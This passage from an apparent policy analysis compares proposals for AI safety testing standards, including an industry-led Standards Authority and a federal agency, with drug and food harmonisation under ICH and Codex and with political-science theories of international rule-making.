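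The supervisor would also decide who counts as a frontier developer. Thomas gives it that job because existing members would be tempted to set the boundary to their own advantage. The Standards Authority would set the benchmarks itself, and its companies would answer to nobody outside it. In contrast, drug companies help write ICH's guidelines and food companies send people to Codex meetings, but only governments can adopt the final texts.

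Competition law is another difficulty. Hassabis suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the risks became serious enough. If three rivals arranged this privately, a competition authority might reasonably ask whether their aim was public safety or profit. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for cooperation on safety. Until it does, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the companies from antitrust claims.

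One legal advantage of having no supervisor is that the Standards Authority could start work without waiting for Congress, as long as it did not try to compel anyone. A private body that only publishes voluntary test methods raises far fewer constitutional questions than one that can fine a company or stop a release.

### What an industry body could do better

The best argument for industry money is that governments struggle to hire the people needed to test frontier models. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. At that salary, CAISSI's whole $10 million budget would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. In principle, Congress could let an agency pay such salaries and raise money from AI companies, but Thomas points out that it has never given a direct regulator both freedoms. Congress has repeatedly set up supervised industry bodies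 instead, including for electricity grids and horse racing.

An industry body could also keep its tests up to date. Hassabis suggests revising them about every three months at first and dropping any that have become too easy. The EU's committees have been working on their AI standards for more than three years.

Access to models is a more doubtful advantage, because it would still depend on the companies' consent. The founders could give their own body early access without waiting for a law, and its staff would know what to ask for. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies now grant access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. They propose requiring companies to commit to several years of funding and access in the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This would include access to models used only inside the company.

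Rivalry between companies might help with enforcement. Some rules burden one developer more than another, so at least one company will usually want a particular rule enforced. This works when a single company breaks a rule, but not when all of them would prefer a weaker one.

### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is not about whether AI needs guardrails but "over who writes them". Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes with all three companies.

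"Cartel" is too strong a word for this plan, because companies in many industries write common tests. These companies also asked for federal oversight first, and went ahead alone after the White House failed to provide it. The charge would be much fairer if the founders set the entry rules, kept competitors off the board and used their tests to decide who could sell a model. They have not yet said what the membership rules will be.

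Costs could shut out smaller companies even if nobody intended it. Suppose a review costs a developer $5 million, including staff time. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most startups. Thomas would for now cover any developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and argues that taking part costs little compared with training such a model. This is a good answer as long as the threshold rises with the frontier, because a fixed threshold would gradually catch smaller developers as computing became cheaper.

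Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, cannot recall a model that fails a later test, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. These developers may also earn nothing from the companies that run their models, so they have little reason to pay for testing. Thomas would put the burden on whoever offers the model to American users, and have the government keep a register of approved models and test them at public expense. The Standards Authority has no public money to do this. Its planners reportedly expect to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments. That would spare those developers the cost, but they may later have to follow standards they did not help write.

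### Choosing tests that everyone can pass

Hassabis's body would at first consult the AI companies when developing its tests. This is hard to avoid, because the companies know the most about how their models fail. But they could steer the body towards tests that their models already pass. Drug companies had a similar opportunity when they could choose which engineered mice to use in their cancer studies.

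Developers can also train a model on the questions in a public test, or on very similar ones, so that its score rises without any real improvement. Hassabis proposes that the body eventually write "held-out" tests, whose questions the developers never see. That would help a great deal with this problem, but it would not stop the companies from influencing which dangers the body tests for or how bad a result has to be before it matters.

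Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded testing to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues would use only non-industry money to define "safe" and "tested", let companies pay for shared testing equipment, and have independent institutions do the evaluations. Thomas prefers a levy on computing providers, so that no developer can threaten to withhold its contribution. The levy would reduce any single company's power, but Nguyen and colleagues' separation of roles and funding addresses the conflict of interest more directly.

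Independent governors would help only if they were independent in practice. Thomas would require each candidate to win majorities among both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This should produce governors the companies respect, but it also lets the companies reject anyone they expect to be too tough.

### Amodei's alternative

In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving government a stronger role through a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft. Coin Insider reports that models above a computing threshold would need outside audits for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If a model failed, the government could have its release "blocked or reversed". According to Axios, the agency would have this power from the first day, whereas Hassabis would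 start with voluntary reviews.

Amodei's agency would settle who has the final word, and no company could avoid it by leaving. Its main weakness is its exposure to political pressure. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and argues that a private board would be better protected. CAISSI lost two directors within months, which illustrates the problem. But a private board would give only partial protection, since the White House persuaded companies to withhold models from British testers in September without controlling their boards.

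Anthropic joined the plan for the Standards Authority. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already talking before Amodei publicly called in September for them to coordinate on testing. A private body is compatible with a later government agency if the body develops the methods and the agency makes the decisions. The Cato Institute recommends roughly this division of labour, with several specialized private bodies, such as one for biological risks under the health department, and the government deciding whether to block a model. It is concerned that developers might then choose the most lenient body.

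Congress has also considered having the government license the auditors. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a bill that would have CAISSI issue the licenses and require frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, not only whether it had followed its own safety plan. However, the bill's text did not appear to force a company to act on the auditors' advice.

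### How American tests could become the world's default

Hassabis hopes an American framework will become a starting point for international standards. It could spread even if no foreign government agreed to it. If the United States required models to pass the tests before release there, foreign developers who wanted American customers would have to take them, just as foreign drug companies once followed the FDA's rules to reach the largest market. American companies also make most of the leading models. A small country without its own testers might accept the certificate that came with a model, since its only other choices would be to ban the model or let it in unchecked.

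The Standards Authority could have this effect even without the power to block releases. Its test formats and incident categories might be the only detailed ones available, and auditors it certified could sell their services abroad. Thomas would require foreign companies to comply with the rules but deny them votes and board seats, partly because foreigners cannot get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests.

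Google's framework describes a future system of reciprocity, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. This ambitious form of mutual recognition is rare, though the EU's members have it with each other. It would suit the United States very well, because most countries have no frontier models to test and would simply accept American decisions.

Foreign regulators could ask for the evidence behind a certificate and set their own thresholds, as chemical regulators do with each other's studies. But the American plans would make this difficult. Held-out tests have to stay secret, so outsiders cannot easily check them, and the US government may classify the most alarming results because they could be valuable to an enemy. A foreign institute might then learn that a model had passed without learning how close it came to failing. The institute could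 get around the secrecy by writing its own held-out questions on the same subjects and comparing the scores.

Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the start. Allies have some bargaining power, because a certificate is worth much more to a company if other countries accept it.

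Governments can also write their own requirements, as the EU has done. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that Australia announced in November that it would create an AI safety regulator and require independent evaluations, with legislation due in early 2027. Both governments could still accept the American tests from any auditor who also gave the full results to their own regulators, and require a separate evaluation from developers who refused to allow this. A company might leave a small market over such a condition, so smaller countries would do better to impose it together.

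## What separated agreement from stalemate across the cases

The AI institutes took 20 months to get from their first meeting to detailed guidance on testing models, while the United States and the EU took more than 20 years to rely fully on each other's drug factory inspections. The agreement on inspections did not take longer because the science was harder. American and European inspectors already looked for much the same faults in 1998, whereas the AI institutes began without knowing why their scores on primary-school maths problems differed.

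The table compares the cases on six conditions that might explain why some disputes ended sooner than others. Several of the entries are judgement calls.

| Case | What was in dispute | Did the main firms want one test? | Were the regulators capable and independent? | Legal force | Could others check the results? | Who supplied the evidence | Time to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICH: length of long-term animal studies | Method | Yes | Capable, but industry held half the seats | Guidance | Yes | Companies | 1 year for rodents, 8 for larger animals |
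| ICH: fewer cancer studies | Method and acceptable risk | Yes | Capable, and more independent after 2012 | Guidance | Partly | Mostly companies | About 7 years, then 11 for the second cut |
| US–EU factory inspections | Trust in inspectors | Probably | Yes, but Europe had 15 to 28 inspectorates | Formal agreement | Only slowly | Inspectors | More than 20 years |
| China in ICH | Trust in trial data | Yes | Improving quickly | Guidance | Rarely | Companies | Joined in 2017, data still in dispute |
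| Codex: growth drugs | Values and trade | Exporters did | Capable | Voluntary, but counts at the WTO | Mostly | Mostly companies | 8 to 11 years for the last two, then a split vote |
| Codex: testing modified crops | Method | Probably | Capable | Voluntary, but counts at the WTO | Yes | Developers | 4 years |
| Codex: labelling modified food | Values | No | Capable | Voluntary, but counts at the WTO | Hardly relevant | Few facts in dispute | About 20 years, with no common rule |
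| AI: the Network's guidance | Method | Unclear | Skilled, mostly without legal powers | Voluntary | Yes, for models anyone can download | The institutes | 20 months |
| AI: access before release | Security and control | Mixed | Uneven | None | No | Developers | No agreement |
| AI: the Standards Authority | Who writes the rules | Some did | No regulator involved | Voluntary | Undecided | Developers | Not launched |

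Ten rows are too few to test six conditions, which would have 64 possible combinations even if each could only be present or absent. The rows are also not independent, since six of them come from ICH and Codex. The cases were chosen because they are well known, and officials who drop an idea for a common test after one meeting leave few records, so the table probably overstates how common agreement is. Knowing that a dispute never ended also makes it easy to conclude that it was about values. The table is therefore better for ruling out simple explanations, which takes only one counterexample, than for showing how much each condition matters.

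### Conditions and exceptions

Agreement came quickly when each party preferred any likely common text to having none. Disputes about method tend to fit this pattern, and they usually ended sooner than disputes about values. The clearest contrast is within Codex, which agreed on how to test genetically modified crops but not on whether to label them. Some disputes about thresholds also fit the pattern, and Codex adopts hundreds of pesticide limits with little trouble. Not all disputes outside the realm of values ended quickly, however. The one over factory inspections lasted as long as the one over labels.

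Support from companies helped start talks but did not decide their outcome. Drug companies were paying for repeated studies, so they helped fund ICH. In the early 1990s they asked to test for cancer in only one species, but a rule that sometimes allows this did not come until 2022. Beef exporters won Codex limits for growth hormones, but this did not get their meat into Europe. Still, none of the ten rows shows governments agreeing on a test that the main firms opposed as a group.

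Who supplied the evidence made surprisingly little difference to whether the parties agreed. Companies supplied most of it in the drug and food cases, both quick and deadlocked. Regulators' independence didn't separate the cases either, since ICH wrote many of its guidelines while industry held half the seats on its steering committee. Both factors probably matter more to the quality of a test, as the dispute over ICH's engineered mice showed.

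Being able to check results matters most after governments have agreed on a text. China adopted ICH's guidelines in full, but American regulators seldom visit Chinese hospitals and remain wary of trials run only in China. American and European regulators began to rely on each other only after FDA staff had observed audits of European inspectorates. Checking cannot settle a dispute about values, though. Codex members agreed on the science of zilpaterol and still split over the standard.

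The table doesn't include deadlines, but they seem to have helped. The group that wrote the guideline on modified crops had a fixed time limit, while the permanent labelling committee could continue indefinitely. The 1998 agreement on inspections had no penalty for missing its timetable, but the version that worked had one.

### Do the largest markets decide?

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that governments with large markets write the world's rules. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he calls agreement among these powers "necessary and sufficient" for effective global governance, and he counted only the United States and the EU as such powers at the time. They agree when a common rule would benefit them more than changing their own rules would hurt them. Changing rules hurts most in mature industries such as farming, where people cannot easily move to other work and so fight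 harder to keep the existing rules. If the powers agree but smaller countries object, the powers can move the talks to a smaller group.

ICH fits this account well. Its founders held nearly all of the market for new drugs and chose to work outside the WHO. Drezner's example of failure is genetically modified food, where the United States and the EU promoted rival rules and other countries split between them. Drezner is right about approvals and labels but overlooks the common test guideline that both accepted in 2003.

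Factory inspections are a bigger problem for the theory. The two largest markets signed an agreement on them in 1998, but it had little effect for nearly two decades. Drezner could reply that the FDA's reluctance shows there was no real agreement, but if the only sign of real agreement is that the rules work, no case could disprove the theory. A reply to Drezner, also in Cato Unbound (2007), accepts that states still matter but says the essay badly overstates their role.

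For AI, Drezner's theory predicts rival standards, with the Network on one side and China's new organization on the other, until the United States, the EU and now China agree. It also predicts that calls from smaller countries would change little. The theory gives some reason for optimism about agreeing on methods, because AI testing is young and few people have built careers or laboratories around one method, so changing methods is easier now than it will be later.

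### Regulators with the means to act

Bach and Newman (2008), in *Governing Lipitor and Listerine*, found that market size wrongly predicts who gained influence over international drug rules. Between 1990 and 2003, the American share of the world drug market rose from 31.1% to 49.1% and the EU's fell from 37.8% to 27.8%, yet Europe's influence over those rules grew.

They attribute this to regulatory capacity, which requires expert staff, a coherent authority and the power to impose penalties, including keeping a product off the market. If only one of two large markets has this capacity, it imposes its rules on foreign firms. If both have it, their regulators can cooperate. If neither does, companies coordinate among themselves.

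In cosmetics, the United States relied mostly on a self-regulation scheme that companies ran, while the EU kept binding lists of permitted and forbidden ingredients. Other countries moved towards the EU's approach. Ten Southeast Asian countries essentially copied the European rules in 2003, Japan moved closer to them, and China banned many of the same substances in 2007. Many American firms also followed European rules worldwide, because that was cheaper than making different versions for different markets.

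The theory helps explain the delay over inspections, since Europe had no single inspectorate for the FDA to assess. But capacity does not make regulators willing to agree. Both sides in the hormone dispute had capable regulators and still spent years in litigation.

No government yet has all three parts of regulatory capacity for frontier AI. Britain's AISI has the experts but cannot keep a model off the market. The EU can demand access to models and fine their developers, but its technical standards are late. The US government has forced a company to withdraw models, yet its testing centre is small and has lacked steady leadership. China can keep a chatbot from the public, but its most detailed tests mainly cover what the chatbot writes.

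The theory predicts that with capacity this patchy, companies will mostly coordinate among themselves, as three are trying to do with the Standards Authority. If Europe built up its expertise while the United States relied on that body, European rules could spread as they did for cosmetics. The comparison is limited because replacing a cosmetic ingredient is much easier than removing a dangerous ability from a model.

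Bach and Newman also define power as the ability to change what happens if talks fail. The White House used this kind of power when it asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, since Britain had until then arranged access directly with the companies.

### Who gains from private standards

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied the private bodies that write international accounting and product standards, using surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. They found that a country's economic power mattered less than how well its firms and other interested groups were organized at home (*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, The Regulatory Review, 2011). Groups that learned about a proposal early and presented a common position tended to win. American institutions did this well in finance, as did European institutions in manufactured goods.

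ICH was only partly private, but its early years fit the argument. The European Commission spoke for twelve countries and had just gone through the same process with them. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* describes ICH's early guidelines as reflecting European standards. Even with a single voice, Europe did not win every dispute, as the FDA blocked the proposal to drop the mouse study.

This theory is more useful for predicting who will gain from an AI standard than whether there will be one. The founders of the Standards Authority would know about its proposals first because they would write them. Europeans should have an advantage in ISO, the main international body for product standards, but it is hard to see so far, since ISO's AI committee chose a definition of risk that does not suit the EU's AI Act. ISO wrote its main AI standards before the Act was finished, so Europe had no settled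 position to defend.

Büthe and Mattli also studied fields in which everyone recognized one body as the rule-maker. In AI, several bodies could fill that role, and a developer that loses an argument in one can promote a different standard in another.

### When legal force hardens positions

A binding rule is easier to enforce but can be harder to negotiate. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) builds on a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which governments first bargain over a rule and then enforce it. If they expect the rule to last for decades, they have more reason to comply, because they would lose future cooperation by cheating. They also have more reason to hold out for the version they prefer.

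After the WTO began to use Codex standards in 1995, food scientists at Codex had to work alongside more people whose job was to protect exports. Shaffer and Pollack cite a count of the diplomats and officials from trade, finance and industry ministries who attended the Codex committee on general principles. The number rose from 10 in 1992 to 41 in 2001.

The EU helped create a separate treaty on genetically modified organisms, the Biosafety Protocol, and cited it when the United States challenged European rules at the WTO. The WTO panel's 2006 decision was more than 1,000 pages long but avoided the question of whether modified foods were safe. The panel found for the United States largely on procedural grounds. Shaffer and Pollack think it was being cautious because of the wider conflict. That is plausible but hard to prove from the text of the ruling.

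Legal force does not always cause deadlock. Codex adopted the guideline on modified crops and hundreds of pesticide limits while the same WTO rules applied. Shaffer and Pollack expect trouble mainly where governments disagree about who should bear the costs and can take the dispute to several overlapping bodies. Their two-stage account also explains why a legal deadline could help with factory inspections. By 2017 the two sides had settled most of the terms and mainly needed a reason to finish.

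This theory fits the cases best, partly because it is a weaker claim than Drezner's. It suggests that the Network's members agreed on their guidance fairly easily because so little depended on it. If EU regulators used the guidance to decide whether to fine a company for failing to evaluate its model properly, American officials and companies would probably argue much harder over the next edition.

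### How AI tests differ from drug and food tests

An AI benchmark can stop being useful within months, far faster than ICH revises a guideline. ISO is no quicker than ICH. It typically revises its standards every five years, although *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that a committee may start sooner. This difference is a reason to agree on longer-lasting procedures, such as how to choose a benchmark, when to retire it and what records to keep, rather than copy ICH's detailed guidelines. Negotiators also have less reason to hold out over short-lived tests.

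The models also keep changing. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a certified model may behave differently on prompts the certification did not cover. Governments would therefore need to agree on when a developer must repeat a test, as well as how to run it.

Regulators can publish the whole method of a toxicity test, but evaluators may have to keep some AI test questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Regulators trust foreign drug and chemical studies partly because they can read exactly what the laboratory did, so the lesson from those fields applies less well to AI. Drug regulators did face a similar problem, however, when contaminated heparin passed the standard tests. Institutes could share secret questions under confidentiality agreements, but each additional laboratory makes a leak more likely.

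The most serious difference between AI tests and those for drugs and food is that some AI results are matters of national security. A confidential toxicity study is valuable to a drug company's competitors, but a secret result about a model's hacking ability could help an enemy attack. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, attributes the new rules on testing frontier models to governments' "profound national security concerns". Those same concerns give governments a reason not to share the results, which greatly weakens the lesson from drugs and food.

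Codex made progress on modified crops by setting aside ethical and environmental questions, and AI negotiators could try to set aside military ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report with Chinese and British co-leads, excludes military uses and calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce comparable evidence. But a test of whether a model can break into a power company's network is both civilian and military, so a strict exclusion would remove some of the tests that governments care about most.

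Few countries require approval before a developer releases a model. AI developers therefore have less duplicated testing to avoid than drug companies had, and can usually refuse an evaluator without losing sales. This makes the lesson from ICH less applicable to AI, because much of the motive that kept ICH together is missing. The lack of approval rules helps in one respect, because AI regulators could agree before they have many conflicting rules to change, while ICH had to reconcile rules that had been diverging since the 1960s.

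Countries so far have few thresholds to harmonize. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, whereas aviation experts settled on one in a billion. China's pass marks for chatbots are a partial exception. Most countries still have to decide what thresholds they want before they can negotiate shared ones.

The leading AI developers are mostly in two rival states, while ICH's founders were allies. China's record in ICH suggests that rivals can adopt the same test guidelines, so the lesson about writing common methods still mostly applies. ICH tells us much less about whether rivals would accept each other's results, which was difficult even between the United States and Europe. The small number of developers is an advantage. Belfield expects international rules for frontier models to concern only 5 to 10 companies,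 far fewer than the drug factories that American and European inspectors must cover.

### Proposals for an international body

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's oversight met international standards. The OECD evaluates national programmes for monitoring chemical laboratories in a similar way, and this part of the plan fits the cases well. Certifying countries would save governments from having to separately assess every foreign developer or each other.

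The proposed enforcement is more doubtful. *International Governance of Civilian AI* suggests that countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. A penalty that large would give governments a strong reason to fight over the details of the standards, as they did at Codex. The ban would also be hard to apply to a car or a phone if engineers in several countries had used AI to design its parts.

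*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar body, drawing on the organizations for civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The body could monitor whether countries adopted its standards and help those that struggled to meet them. The drug and food cases support including that help, since poor countries often adopted standards they had little part in writing, and some local producers closed because they could not afford to comply.

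Belfield's proposal gives countries a stronger reason to join. An International AI Agency would certify national rules, and only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced AI chips. This restriction could provide some of the pressure that drug regulators exert through their power to refuse approval. It would work much better on countries that need foreign chips than on the United States, whose companies design most of them. Countries that already see safety rules as a way to deny them technology would have good reason to see this restriction the same way. Belfield acknowledges that the plan also depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power.

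*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government license private standards bodies. Developers that joined one and passed its yearly audits would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models, which would give them a reason to take part even where no law requires testing. But the protection would apply only under the law of the state or country that granted it, so foreign governments would have no particular reason to trust the certificates. A developer can also release several models between audits.

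Wasi and colleagues want each AI system to come with a machine-readable file of standard information on bias, energy use and the origin of its training data. Governments could require the file when they buy software, without a treaty. This is the closest proposal to ICH's common format for drug applications. It is probably also the easiest to agree on, because each country could keep its own thresholds. As described, however, the file's core measures do not cover dangerous abilities such as hacking.

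The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) favours a system centred on the United Nations. Its membership would be as broad as Codex's, so poorer countries would have a say. But the EU and China kept their bans on ractopamine after losing the vote at Codex, and a UN vote would be no more likely to make the United States or China open its companies' unreleased models to foreign testers.

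*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* comes closer to the pattern in the cases because it matches the group of countries to the subject. It rates a group of American allies high for speed and expertise but low for legitimacy, and a global group low for speed and expertise but high for legitimacy. Talks between the United States and China fall between the two on speed and legitimacy, and would suit subjects such as incident response plans. Two years later the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The paper's suggestion that allies should agree on safety thresholds looks less promising, because the United States and the EU could not agree on hormones in beef and the Network has not yet tried to set any threshold.

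*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews arguments that AI is more likely to end up with several overlapping institutions than a single world body. Governments would then have more chances to take a dispute to the institution where they expected to win. Belfield proposes building the agency out of the existing Network, which would at least reduce the number of new institutions. The agency would start with joint evaluations and add monitoring and inspections later. Chemical regulators followed a similar order, agreeing first on test methods and some years later on how to check each other's laboratories.
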